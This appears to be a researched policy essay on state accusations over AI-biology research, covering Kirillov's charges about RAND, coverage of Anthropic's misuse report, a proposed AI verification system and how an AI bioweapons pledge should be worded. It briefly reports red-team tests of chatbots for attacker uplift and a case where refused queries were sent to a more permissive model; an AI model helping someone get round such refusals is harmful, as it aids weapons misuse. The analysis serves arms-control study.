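Governments have so far made few accusations against one another over AI-biology research. Russian officials and newspapers have hinted at a good deal of wrongdoing, and American officials have accused rivals of dangerous biological work without linking it to AI. The only direct accusation against a named state seems to be one made in October 2023 by General Igor Kirillov, then head of Russia's chemical and biological defence troops. He raised AI again in January 2024, in a milder remark about an American drug company.

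### A drug company's warning

At a briefing on 15 January 2024, Kirillov said that AI and machine learning greatly increase the risks of dual-use biological research. According to TASS's *AI, machine learning escalating military bioresearch risk*, he said an American firm had clearly demonstrated this by using AI to create a potential chemical weapon agent.

His example matches a 2022 paper, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, which showed that software for finding medicines could also propose toxic molecules. Sean Ekins, who runs Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, wrote it with three co-authors, including Filippa Lentzos, the observer at the Lugar Center in 2018. The idea came from a conference at the Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The paper describes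 the work as a thought experiment that became a computational proof.

Kirillov's general point was therefore correct, and the researchers had made it before him. But they had only produced designs on a computer, whereas "create" suggests that the company made a poison. At least in TASS's short account, Kirillov also left out that they had published the result as a warning. His example came from chemistry, although he was talking about biology.

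He did not say that the American government was behind the work, but an accuser who wanted to say so could have found material. Ekins (2024), in *The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Chemical Security*, gave the same warning that July at a seminar of CISA, a US government security agency, and mentioned that his company had received more than 20 grants worth about $21.2 million. A government invites a scientist to explain a danger in order to protect itself, but an accuser who leaves out that purpose can make the talk sound like part of a federal poison programme.

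At the same briefing, TASS reported, Kirillov accused the Pentagon of expanding a network of American-controlled laboratories abroad. Listeners could easily connect this accusation with his remark, though he did not connect them himself.

### The charge about RAND

Kirillov had gone further on 31 October 2023, when he said that RAND, an American research organisation that often works for the Pentagon, had "used artificial intelligence capabilities to plan large-scale biological attacks". According to TASS's *US continues biological weapons program*, he also linked RAND to CIA biological projects and said such research was obviously inconsistent with Washington's commitments.

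RAND had studied such attacks. Its researchers played attackers to find out whether chatbots would make planning easier. In the final results, which RAND published in January 2024, teams with a chatbot did not write significantly more workable plans than teams with only the internet. Kirillov described what the researchers did almost accurately, but he presented a test of a danger as preparation for an attack. Russia had done much the same with the 2005 agreement with Ukraine when it left out the words about peaceful purposes.

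Kirillov read out a line from the RAND report about how AI "could assist" an attacker. He or his staff had presumably seen that it was a study of risk, so an honest misunderstanding is less likely, though still possible. He gave no evidence for a CIA link. Even if the CIA had paid for the study, it would have had good reason to ask whether terrorists could use a chatbot in an attack.

In the same briefing he brought up Event 201, an October 2019 exercise in which Johns Hopkins University rehearsed the response to an imaginary coronavirus shortly before COVID-19 appeared. Such exercises will sometimes take place just before a real disaster, and the coincidence then looks sinister.

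Anna Popova, who holds Gennady Onishchenko's former post as Russia's chief sanitary inspector, used similar material at a conference in Sochi in June 2025. According to TASS's *AI poses threat to global biological security*, she said that OpenAI had lifted its ban on military uses of ChatGPT and that other developers had followed. She then described American experiments, including one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which chatbots had given alarming answers about pathogens.

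OpenAI did drop its general ban on military use in January 2024, but it still forbade customers to develop weapons with its products. The experiments were safety tests, which American scientists had publicised because they found the answers worrying. Popova named no government and concluded only that countries should rethink biological security, and many Western specialists would agree.

### Viruses that infect bacteria

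Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, used an AI model called Evo to design 16 new viruses. The journal *Science* published the work in August 2026. CEPA noted that the team made the viruses only to fight bacteria.

On 28 August *Moskovsky Komsomolets*, a Moscow newspaper, interviewed Yuri Zhdanov, a professor of international law, about the research. The interviewer first asked whether the "collective West" was creating a new technology for making biological weapons. Zhdanov said it looked very much like that, but immediately added that it only looked that way, that people should not make sweeping accusations, and that the scientists might be experimenting purely for science, naive as this sounded.

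This is a skilful insinuation, whether or not he planned it, because readers learn what to suspect without the professor accusing anyone. But further down he quoted a British specialist, Patrick Cai, who said the new viruses were no threat to people because they resembled a natural one that infects only bacteria. Cai's explanation answered the opening question, although Zhdanov went on to confuse Evo with ChatGPT.

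On 2 October, RT relayed a warning from an Australian scientist, Lotti Tajouri, that AI could help someone make viruses that attack people, animals or plants. Tajouri may have made this sound too easy, but he did not accuse any country, and neither did RT.

### Anthropic's five cases

The next story came from an American company. On 10 September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a long report on people who had misused them. The biology chapter of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases:

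- a grant application for research that could make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more dangerous
- planning for experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals
- a grant application on how relatives of the smallpox virus escape the immune system
- a collection of animal venoms, with software to design new molecules from them
- the redesign of several toxins on a computer for a national research programme

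Anthropic did not name the countries or institutes, and it withheld many of the biological details. It described the people involved as working scientists and wrote that it did "not assert that they intended harm".

It had several reasons for suspicion. The chikungunya work was meant for a military research institute, although the application suggested that the researchers were civilians. People in these cases hid their locations. The platform behind the chikungunya case sent a more permissive model the questions that Claude would refuse. In the toxin case, the researcher told Claude to keep the progress reports' descriptions vague.

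None of this proves a weapons programme. Anthropic does not offer Claude in the regions concerned, so even a scientist working on a harmless vaccine would have to hide their location to use it. Researchers also complain when a safety filter blocks legitimate questions, and they may keep their results vague to protect unpublished work. Western governments argued in 2022 that Pentagon money did not make Ukrainian laboratories suspect, and the same reasoning should apply to a foreign military institute. But the chikungunya proposal was more worrying than most of the Ukrainian projects, because it aimed to strengthen a virus, not just track one.

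Some journalists left out the uncertainty. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reports that researchers have used the models "to develop biological weapons". CNA's *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* (2026) describes attempts to develop such weapons, as does the headline of Barmann's *Anthropic Says It Shut Down Several Efforts to Use Claude* (2026), published by a San Francisco news site. Barmann's article also mentions a foreign military laboratory.

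The Russian coverage was no worse. AiF's article was headlined *Anthropic сообщила о 5 попытках ученых применить ИИ для создания биооружия* (2026), or "Anthropic reported 5 attempts by scientists to use AI to create bioweapons". Zvezda, the Russian defence ministry's television channel, also wrote of recorded attempts in its headline, but its article explained that Anthropic did not know the purpose of the research and had not named any countries. The article also quoted Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, on how ambiguous the cases were.

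Zvezda took much of this from The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, which put "possible" in the headline and explained the doubt near the top. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* also stressed that Anthropic did not allege harmful intent. But its headline went on to mention "Iran-linked cases", which concerned influence campaigns, surveillance and research on American warships, so a hurried reader could think Iran was behind the biology cases too.

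Most of these mistakes probably came from haste, since "research that could help to make weapons" is hard to fit into a headline. They are still useful to an accuser, because a foreign ministry that wanted to claim that scientists had used American AI to develop biological weapons could now quote an American newspaper.

Other readers doubted the whole account. The National (2026) quoted a social media user who complained that Anthropic makes statements nobody can verify and that the media repeat them. The complaint is fair with respect to outsiders, who cannot question the scientists or visit the institutes without knowing the names. Anthropic said it had shared findings from the chikungunya case with government authorities, who may be able to check more. It withheld the names partly to protect the scientists, which was reasonable because it could not say they had done anything wrong.

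### American and Chinese statements

Anthropic came closer than any government to accusing America's rivals. It wrote that "state actors of concern" were connected with significant dual-use research. But when it reviewed 30 days of activity by what it called adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

In the venom case, Anthropic also mentioned "international compliance assessments" that raise concerns about the use of AI to make weapons from this class of toxins at the location in question. These may be American, since the State Department publishes assessments of other countries' compliance. If so, the US government has already made some kind of accusation about AI and biology, or at least voiced a suspicion. Anthropic did not name the location or the assessments, so readers cannot tell how firm the concern was or what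 supported it.

American intelligence agencies judged in their 2024 threat assessment, quoted in the Pandora Report (2024), that China, Iran, North Korea and Russia can probably still make and use pathogens and toxins. This judgement is about ability and does not mention AI. Many countries with a modern vaccine industry have much of the same ability.

Chinese officials have expressed concern about the use of AI as a weapon, but they do not appear to have accused the United States of using it for biological weapons. They were much less restrained about American laboratories in 2021 and 2022. One opportunity for an accusation came on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay in which he called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger and asked for continued limits on chip sales. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that all parties should work together on AI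 (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*).

That could change without anyone setting out to lie. Nathan Paxton of NTI argues that rivals tend to assume the worst of each other, and that suspicion in one area spreads to others. He writes that if the United States seeks superiority in AI and shuts China out, Chinese leaders may also revise their view of American intentions on biological weapons. An accusation that arose this way would be sincere but could still be false. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed in late September on a channel for handling AI-related incidents. This at least gives them a new way to ask questions in private.

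The public statements differ in what they allege and how much supports them:

| Statement | What it alleges | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kirillov on RAND, October 2023 | The United States acted against its commitments | The study exists, but it tested a danger; he offered nothing to show a hostile purpose |
| Kirillov on the drug company, January 2024 | No violation; a hint about American research | The paper exists and supports his general warning |
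| Popova, June 2025 | No violation; a hint about American companies | Real tests and a real change of policy, without the context |
| Trump at the United Nations, September 2025 | "Many countries" do risky research into biological weapons; no mention of AI in this charge | He named no country and gave no evidence |
| Zhdanov, August 2026 | The West may be developing a weapons technology | None, and he half withdrew it |
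| Anthropic, September 2026 | Unnamed institutions did research that could help to make weapons | The company's own account |

Russia has had little need to use AI research in its accusations, since stored anthrax is easier to describe to a general audience than a computer model. When its diplomats pressed the old charge at the United Nations in October 2026, they talked about Ukrainian laboratories and Tulsi Gabbard's press release.

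### Easy to misdescribe, and sometimes easy to check

AI companies write openly about how their products could help someone make a weapon. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, describes how AI agents and specialised biological software might together support misuse. One of Anthropic's risk reports has a chapter headed "Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production". A photograph of the contents page would look damning, although the entries under that heading are about monitoring, access controls and rewards for people who find flaws in the safeguards.

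Safety tests are even easier to misrepresent. To learn whether a model would help an attacker, a tester has to ask it the questions an attacker would ask, so the record of a thorough test looks a lot like the record of a plot. If companies and governments stopped testing for fear of suspicion, they would know less about the danger.

Military funding adds to the suspicion. Armies pay for AI-biology research because their soldiers need treatments and warning of new diseases, but an accuser can cite the funding and leave out the reason. At an American event in Geneva in December 2025, officials from several departments, including the Department of War, described how AI could help design medical countermeasures and model threats, which requires imagining an attack in some detail.

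An innocent state's hardest problem may be that it has nothing physical for inspectors to examine. In Odesa, inspectors could at least count the strains, but a model is a file that its owner can copy, alter or delete within minutes. If a government shows visitors a harmless model, the accuser can say that the dangerous one is on another computer. Negotiators faced a version of this problem long before AI. According to CEPA, earlier efforts to control biological weapons even considered restrictions on breweries, whose equipment could also grow germs.

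Still, a computer model can leave better evidence than laboratory work. When scientists publish their model and methods, as Evo's developers did, specialists anywhere can examine what the model does. A biologist can refute the claim that the 16 viruses might be weapons by reading which organisms they infect. Open publication does not show what a government does in secret, but it makes a charge about the published work much harder to sustain.

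Logs of what users ask and what the model answers can be better evidence of purpose than a germ collection. In the bird flu case, Anthropic could see that the researcher had exchanged thousands of messages with two of its weakest models, and it judged that the help was mostly clerical. But it would not say what the research was for. Companies do not keep every log, and a government that runs its own model could edit the records before showing them to anyone. Complete logs might clear an innocent laboratory of a specific charge, but they would also expose its secrets. The American negotiator Donald Mahley raised the same objection to inspections in 2001.

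Outside evaluators can test whether a model would help a weapon maker, and if it would not, a charge that depends on that model becomes much weaker. But they cannot tell what the owner of a more capable model intends to do with it. RAND was itself an outside evaluator, and Kirillov based his charge on its work.

### Trump's AI verification system

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He introduced the idea with two accusations. The first, evidently aimed at China, was that reckless experiments overseas had caused the Covid-19 pandemic, and the second was that many countries were still doing risky research into biological weapons. He offered no evidence for either, and the origin of the virus remains disputed.

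Two days later the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the initiative "brilliant". According to TASS's *US President Trump's initiative to halt bioweapons development 'is brilliant'*, he wanted governments to put it in writing. He also said Russia was ready to join a "general renunciation of biological weapons", Antonov reported for Reuters. Russia had already renounced them by joining the BWC, and in these remarks Peskov did not explain how AI should be used to check compliance.

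Few other governments responded in public, perhaps because there was so little to respond to. Zanders points out in The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject. The White House and the State Department released no plan, and the United States submitted no paper on the subject to the BWC working group that December, although the group was then discussing verification.

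Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, suggested at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December that AI could help governments fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, watch supply chains, detect outbreaks and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He also said that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but he did not explain how, and when he returned to verification at the end he did not mention AI. When someone from a non-governmental organisation asked how anyone would know that such a system worked, the speakers avoided the question. Russia blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting, so it lasted one day instead of the planned three.

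Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, agreed that AI could not solve verification by itself but thought diplomats should use the president's interest while it lasted. American governments had been lukewarm about verification for more than twenty years. He proposed using AI, for example, to scan public information for signs of secret programmes and to help poorer countries with their reports. In December 2025 he warned that nothing had followed the speech. A year later the United States does not appear to have presented a verification system to the other members.

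Such a system could help in disputes like the one over Ukraine, but probably not by establishing guilt. The argument in 2022 was about what Russia's documents meant. A program that searched them for warning signs would have flagged the cholera strains in Odesa and the Pentagon funding, and Russia could then have cited the results as impartial support for its accusation. Governments would also want to know who had built the program and what data it was trained on, especially if the United States had built it.

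AI would be more useful for checking an accuser's documents. A model could compare Russia's summary of the 2005 agreement with the original text in seconds and show that the summary leaves out the limit to peaceful purposes. It could also show that Russia counted the same cholera collection in two different ways. A delegate from a small country with no biologists on its staff could check each answer against the documents, without trusting the model or either side.

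## Would a promise not to use AI for biological weapons invite false accusations?

No state appears to have promised not to use AI for biological weapons, so predictions about false accusations have to rest on older promises and on how accusers have behaved. A pledge that repeated the Biological Weapons Convention's ban would probably add little to what accusers can already say, but a pledge not to use certain AI tools could make harmless research count as a violation.

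The four main views are that a pledge helps accusers, that it changes little, that it protects the accused, and that it is worth making only if others can check it. Few writers have addressed this exact question, so the arguments below are partly reconstructed from writing about treaties, inspections and other pledges.

### The argument that a pledge helps accusers

Nobody seems to have published an argument that an AI pledge would invite false accusations, but people have made similar arguments. Donald Mahley warned in 2001 that inspections would invite unfounded allegations. Christopher Park raises a related worry about openness in an annex to *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (2026), a study by Bidgood and Revill for the UN's disarmament research institute. He writes that governments that disclose more about their biological research have to consider that others may deliberately distort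 or exploit what they disclose.

A pledge gives accusers another standard to cite. Suppose a president promises not to use AI to develop biological weapons, and an army laboratory then uses a model to predict which mutations would let a virus escape a vaccine. A rival could call this a breach of the BWC even without the pledge, but with it the rival can also say the president broke a promise. If the pledge covers research, which Article I of the BWC does not mention, the rival may have a new charge to make.

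The pledge also lets an accuser add a charge of hypocrisy. Most people cannot judge whether an experiment on viral mutations is suspicious, but they understand a broken promise. The accuser can play a clip of the speech announcing the pledge and then show a picture of the laboratory.

No official body could dismiss the charge either, because a unilateral promise has no members or meetings. The BWC has both, but they did not end the dispute over Ukraine. Zanders reports that in August 2023 Russia told the convention's working group that its questions were still pending because the 2022 meeting had reached no consensus. The chair replied that the matter was not on the agenda. Russia then submitted its questions as a working paper, which the group had to consider, and said the next day that a member could start Article V proceedings as often as it liked. FAS's *We Need Biological Verification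 and Attribution Tools to Combat Disinformation* adds that Russian delegates complained of American silence even though the United States' answers were on a public UN web page.

These points are much weaker if the pledge only repeats the treaty. The rival in the example could accuse the army laboratory with or without the president's speech. General Kirillov called RAND's chatbot study inconsistent with America's commitments without an AI pledge to cite. The BWC also lacks a judge, so a pledge would not take away any protection the accused has now.

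Refusing to make a pledge also has risks. Once one major power has promised not to use AI for biological weapons, reporters will ask the others why they have not. If a government stays silent for fear of false accusations, accusers may cite its silence against it.

The hypocrisy point is harder to answer. BWC members have promised for half a century not to make these weapons, but few people could name the treaty, and a leader's recent speech is much easier to quote. That seems to give a modest advantage to an accuser who already has an allegation to make.

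### The argument that a pledge changes little

One view is that a pledge would do little to invite false accusations, because accusers choose a target first and then look for a rule it might have broken. China and North Korea mounted an enormous campaign accusing the United States of germ warfare in 1952, when the BWC did not exist and the United States had not ratified the 1925 Geneva Protocol. In 2022 Russia built its case from an old agreement, a patent and the inventory of a germ collection. Article I of the BWC already covers weapons made with AI, so accusers have enough rules to cite without a pledge.

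James Lewis comes close to this view in his article for CEPA, though he is writing about negotiated agreements, not a promise by one state. He thinks that calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons are out of touch with reality, and that governments should ask what existing agreements such as the BWC need. He argues that AI makes it easier to design a sophisticated weapon, but that the weapon would still be hard to deliver and might infect the attacker. In *The INTENT Framework*, Bijl, Cürük and Ding (2025) also defend the BWC's existing text, concluding that its broad, intent-based definition can adapt to present and future technology.

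Other specialists are less satisfied with the treaty. Giordano (2026), in *Breaking (Bad) Biotech*, wants a revised BWC that explicitly addresses the new risks, including those from AI. *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, from the US military research institute INSS, is milder. It argues that existing treaties are not obsolete, but that their drafters had in mind state programmes that grew germs in secure facilities, while universities, start-ups and contract laboratories can now do much of the relevant work. This makes the ban harder to enforce, but it does not show that the ban leaves anything out, and one government's promise about its own conduct would do little to help supervise a start-up.

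A pledge could still matter in a few cases. For a state outside the BWC, such as Israel, it would be a new commitment. A pledge that covered research would go beyond Article I, so it would be a new commitment even for BWC members. Any pledge could also affect what rivals believe about each other, which is the usual reason for making one.

### The argument that a pledge protects the accused

This argument is mostly a reconstruction, but it builds on advice from Bidgood and Revill, who studied three unilateral initiatives from the Cold War and its aftermath. They recommend that governments state the scope and limits of such a promise. They also recommend that governments show publicly that they are keeping it, whether or not anyone reciprocates or believes it.

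If a pledge is precise, a government accused of breaking it can ask which project the charge concerns, which AI model the scientists used, and what they did with it that the pledge forbids. The Security Council had no such list of questions in 2022.

The promise could also commit a government to answer every documented question about its AI-biology research within 60 days and to publish the question alongside the answer. BWC members have agreed to respond to charges, but that agreement has no deadline. Answering would be tedious for an innocent government, while a guilty one would risk having a defector or a leaked file expose each new lie.

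That difference affects the pledge's value as evidence. Political scientists call a statement "cheap talk" if a dishonest government can make it as easily as an honest one. A "costly signal" is harder for a dishonest government to send. A bare pledge on AI is cheap talk for a BWC member, because the member gives up nothing it was still allowed to do. Nixon gave up more with his renunciation, since he had weapons to destroy.

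The main problem with the argument is that an accuser does not have to accept the accused's definitions. If the pledge covers only certain projects, a rival can ask why the government left out the others, or ignore the pledge and base its accusation on Article I. Lewis recalls that in talks on conventional arms, China was always careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. Rivals will assume that a government drafting its own pledge has done the same.

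An accuser with a large staff could also abuse the duty to explain by raising new issues while the accused is still answering the old ones, as Russia did in Geneva. A government that promised to answer everything might have little time for other work. A government making the pledge would therefore need to say in advance that it will answer each documented claim once, and again only if someone produces new evidence. Accusers would call this stonewalling, but other governments could see that the rule was set before the dispute began.

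### The argument that only a pledge with checks is worth making

Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the Security Council for a ban on AI bioweapons and proposed evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess the most advanced AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He listed these as separate areas for cooperation, so he may well think that a ban without checks is better than no ban. FAS wants the BWC to have a legally binding verification mechanism, along with better methods for telling civilian research from military research, but it does not discuss unilateral pledges.

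There is a strong case that an unchecked pledge is worthless, though neither source quite says so. A violator would make the promise as readily as anyone else, so other governments would learn nothing from it. The Soviet Union joined the BWC and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. When Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in 1985, Reagan's officials dismissed the move as propaganda, partly because they distrusted test bans that nobody could verify and that Moscow could easily reverse. On this view, an unchecked AI pledge would give accusers a new text to quote without providing any evidence the accused could use in their defence.

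But Nixon's unchecked promise to give up biological weapons seems to have helped bring about the BWC, even though Soviet generals thought it was a lie. The United States tried to prove it was keeping the promise by publishing information about its research and inviting the Soviet health minister, who came, to a converted weapons site. Sergei Rogov, a leading Russian expert on the United States, later told Western scholars that the Soviet military would not have believed the Americans whatever proof they offered. Yet by August 1970 American diplomats were reporting signs that Moscow might accept a separate treaty on biological weapons, which it had resisted. A year later the two governments put forward identical drafts of the BWC. Both also wanted progress on nuclear arms, so Nixon's promise was not the only cause.

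In another contribution to the same study, Rabia Akhtar points to the 1988 agreement in which India and Pakistan promised not to attack each other's nuclear sites. It has no outside verification, and she counts it among the region's limited but durable acts of restraint. Unlike a hidden AI project, however, an attack on a nuclear site would be obvious.

Insisting on checks could also mean waiting a very long time. Nobody has shown how to verify that a government is not misusing a model it keeps to itself, and some governments would resist being checked. Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the same Council meeting quotes Russia's deputy ambassador as saying that states should decide at national level how to keep AI under human control, which leaves little room for foreign evaluators. A government that wants to make a pledge soon will have to choose between partial checks and none.

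### What a charge is worth to a listener

Someone who knows nothing about a laboratory has to judge an accusation against it largely by who the accuser is. A small calculation, using only invented numbers, shows how much this matters.

Suppose that 5% of the governments that make an AI disavowal secretly break it. A careful accuser speaks up in 60% of the cases where there is a real violation, and mistakenly in 3% of the cases where there is none. By Bayes' rule, which tells a listener how to revise a probability in the light of new evidence, the chance that a charge from this accuser is true is

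(0.05 × 0.60) ÷ (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.03) ≈ 0.51.

A reckless accuser speaks up in 90% of the true cases and 80% of the false ones. The result is easier to see with 10,000 imaginary cases for each accuser, of which 500 are violations and 9,500 are not:

| Who makes the charge | True charges | False charges | Chance that a charge is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The careful accuser | 300 | 285 | About 51% |
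| The reckless accuser | 450 | 7,600 | About 6% |
| Either, and the listener thinks both equally likely | 750 | 7,885 | About 9% |

The careful accuser's charge should alarm the listener, because it raises the probability of a violation from 5% to about 50%. The reckless accuser catches more violators, but its charges hardly change the probability because it makes them almost as often when there is no violation.

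The last row matters most for real violators, because it shows how a reckless accuser can protect them. If listeners cannot tell the two accusers apart, a well-founded warning raises their belief in a violation to only 9%, and they will probably ignore it. Something like this may have happened in the early 1980s, when the United States was right about anthrax in Sverdlovsk and probably wrong about yellow rain. A neutral government had no easy way to know which American charge to believe.

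Nobody knows the true rates for any government, and a listener can judge a charge better by reading the evidence than by relying on rates like these. The example still helps show what a pledge would change. Suppose the pledge's wording is so loose that innocent research often looks like a breach, and the careful accuser's rate of false charges doubles to 6%. The chance that one of that accuser's charges is true then drops from 51% to about 34%. If the pledge instead came with prompt explanations that led the careful accuser to drop two out of three mistaken suspicions, the chance would rise to about 76%.

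The pledge would make much less difference to the reckless accuser. Even if loose wording raised its rate of false charges from 80% to 90%, the chance that its charges are true would fall only from about 6% to 5%. The wording matters more for governments that are trying to make accurate accusations, and for the listeners who depend on them. The usual fear that a pledge would help propagandists may therefore be misplaced, since they will make accusations anyway.

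### Purpose, tool or activity

In a hypothetical case, a public institute wants to make an influenza vaccine that will still work in three years. Its scientists use an AI model to predict which mutations would let the virus escape people's current antibodies. They make the mutated surface proteins, but not the whole virus, and test vaccines against them. The defence ministry pays a third of the cost because influenza spreads quickly in barracks.

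Whether this project breaks an AI disavowal depends entirely on how the government worded it:

| Wording of the pledge | Does the project break it? | What an accuser has to show |
|---|---|---|
| By purpose: no use of AI to develop biological weapons | No | That the institute wants a weapon |
| By tool: no use of AI models to design parts of dangerous viruses | Yes | That the institute used such a model |
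| By activity: no use of AI to make viruses that escape immunity | No, but only because the scientists stopped at proteins | That they made a whole virus with the mutations |

Wording the pledge by tool is the most dangerous option for an innocent government. The accuser can prove the breach from the institute's own publications, and the government cannot deny it. Listeners will hear that the government broke its promise about biological weapons, even though nobody was making a weapon. NTI's Nathan Paxton writes that people can learn almost nothing about a user's intent from the use of a biological tool, but under a pledge worded by tool, they would judge intent on that basis. The pledge would also not cover a real weapon that scientists had made by older methods.

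The purpose wording protects the vaccine project as well as Article I does, but it has the same weakness. An accuser can point to the defence money and the escape mutations and assert a hostile purpose. The government then has to argue about its motives, as Ukraine did over its cholera strains, though it would have had to do that even without the pledge.

A pledge that bans specific activities works best when those activities leave traces and have few innocent uses. Making a whole virus, for example, requires DNA orders, laboratory space and notes, all of which someone could examine. But it is hard to decide which steps to ban. An accuser could say that predicting the mutations was the first step towards making the virus, and a scientist might one day have a good reason to take the next step. A short list of activities would also miss other routes to a weapon, such as a new toxin.

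The safest wording would probably combine two of these. The government would define its ban by purpose, as the treaty does, and add a list of activities that are allowed but require review and a public notice. If the influenza team forgot to ask for the review, the government could admit a lapse in procedure without admitting to a weapon. The government could also show that a review took place more easily than it could show that something never happened. The United States has already proposed a positive AI pledge of this kind for nuclear weapons, under which states would keep humans in control of every action critical to decisions about using them (Washington Examiner, *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*).

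CEPA's version of a political commitment refers to research that uses AI to develop "advanced" biological weapons, so an accuser could ask whether the signatories meant to keep simple ones. The drafters should say whose conduct the pledge covers. Kirillov's remark about an American drug company shows how easily an accuser can use a private firm's experiment to cast suspicion on a government. Article IV requires a state to prevent companies on its territory from doing banned work, which is different from promising that no company will ever do it.

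### What happened to other unilateral pledges

In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which are launched from Earth to hit satellites. In the UNIDIR study, Sarah Erickson writes that the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on such tests that December, with other states contributing to the text. By 2025, she writes, Italy was suggesting that governments consider a legally binding version, and 54 companies from 17 countries had endorsed the commitment, but the other major space powers had not yet reciprocated.

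The United States seems not to have faced any prominent accusation of breaking this promise, most likely because a missile that destroys a satellite leaves debris that several countries and private firms can track. When Russia destroyed one of its old satellites in November 2021, the United States reported more than 1,500 trackable pieces, and Russia confirmed the test the next day. A false charge would fail just as quickly, because anyone tracking the satellite by radar could see that it was still there.

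The American promise not to destroy satellites in missile tests bans an activity whatever its purpose, and that activity has almost no innocent use. A promise not to use AI for biological weapons would be harder to check, because a breach could take place on a computer in a locked room and would look much like medical research from outside.

Russia's pledge not to be the first to place weapons in outer space is a closer parallel. Russia has put the idea to the UN every year since 2014. A satellite that can approach another one to repair it may also be able to damage it, so whether it is a weapon depends partly on its owner's purpose. In May 2024 the Pentagon said that Russia had launched a satellite that was probably a weapon, and Russia denied it. Outsiders could track the satellite's orbit but could not tell from observation whether it was a weapon.

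In January 2019, when the United States was accusing Russia of breaking a treaty by means of a new cruise missile, the Russian government displayed the missile and invited foreign representatives to see it. Dmitry Stefanovich, who describes the episode in the UNIDIR study, says Washington and most NATO capitals seemingly ignored the event, and he thinks they missed an opportunity. They had some reason to stay away, because the dispute was about the missile's range, which visitors could not judge by looking at it. A government that showed visitors a harmless AI model would have the same difficulty.

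These cases also suggest that the way a government announces a promise affects how others receive it. Gorbachev told Washington about his halt to nuclear testing only a day before he told the world, which made it look like a stunt. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush sent someone to brief Gorbachev and then telephoned him before announcing cuts in nuclear weapons on television. Gorbachev soon answered with cuts of his own. But the two men trusted each other by then, and Bush's cuts were large, so the telephone call may explain little of Gorbachev's response.

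Tong Zhao, another contributor, notes that Russia and China reacted badly to the anti-satellite promise. He argues that they now resist a sensible proposal more strongly when it comes from Washington than from a third country. China might not call an American AI disavowal a fraud, but it could easily call it inadequate. In September 2026, Yicai reported, China's foreign ministry said that individual countries or companies could hardly produce an effective solution for AI on their own. If a country outside the rivalry made the first disavowal, Russia and China would have less reason to criticize it, and the larger powers could copy a text that none of them had written.

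### What would make false charges fail, and what it would give away

A government can do several things to protect itself against a false charge. Most of them involve showing something to people it does not trust, so it has to weigh the benefit against what a rival would learn.

A government can publish a description of its work before anyone complains. Zanders recommends that the European Union list all its biological assistance in a yearly report and keep old reports on the same web page, so that readers can see a consistent record over time. He also wants the scientists who do the work, not only the managers, to brief other governments. For AI-biology research, an entry might give a project's aim, its funder, the type of model and the result of any safety review.

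Disclosure alone does little to settle accusations. In *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a 2024 essay collection, Clarisse Bertherat and three colleagues call transparency necessary but not sufficient, according to NTI's summary. Russia built much of its case from public documents and presented some of them as captured secrets. But a reader who finds the original document, with its date and stated purpose, can see what the accuser left out.

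A list of defensive projects also shows a rival which diseases a government fears and perhaps which ones its soldiers have no protection against. Park suggests that a government could instead describe how it reviews biodefence research, and who in the government can see that research, without describing the research itself. It could also publish its military doctrine and training on biological weapons. An army that meant to use such weapons on a large scale would have to train many soldiers, and a doctrine that many soldiers know is hard to keep secret. Publishing doctrine and training would not rule out a small programme run by an intelligence agency.

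As another compromise, a government could write a full project plan, keep it secret, and publish only its cryptographic fingerprint, a short string of characters calculated from the file. The fingerprint would reveal almost nothing to rivals, but changing a single word of the plan would change it. If someone later accused the project, the government could show the plan to a few trusted experts, who could use the fingerprint to confirm that the plan hadn't changed since the government published the fingerprint. This wouldn't prove that the scientists had followed the plan.

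Georgia invited experts to visit the Lugar Center in 2018, and the visit produced good evidence about the building but weaker evidence about past activity there. Visitors to an AI-biology laboratory could query a model on the host's computers, read a sample of its logs and interview the staff.

In the invented example, suppose that visitors would uncover four out of five real violations and would never condemn an innocent laboratory. Among the governments that the careful accuser charged, 60 violators and all 285 innocent governments would pass the visit. A clean report would then lower the chance of guilt from 51% to about 17%. Real visitors would probably do worse with AI, because the host can keep a second model somewhere else.

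Visits reveal more than any written disclosure. A visitor who questions a model for long enough learns what it can do, and its logs may contain unpublished results or the weak points of a vaccine. If the model's files leaked, a rival would have the model. The host can limit the damage by keeping the files on its own machines and choosing visitors from several countries, but the accuser can object to each restriction.

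A government could announce what evidence it requires before it will answer an accusation in full. It might ask for a named project, legible documents and some reason to think the purpose was hostile. Zanders notes that after the 2022 vote, several members of the Security Council said an accuser could not simply reuse evidence that had failed to convince another formal meeting.

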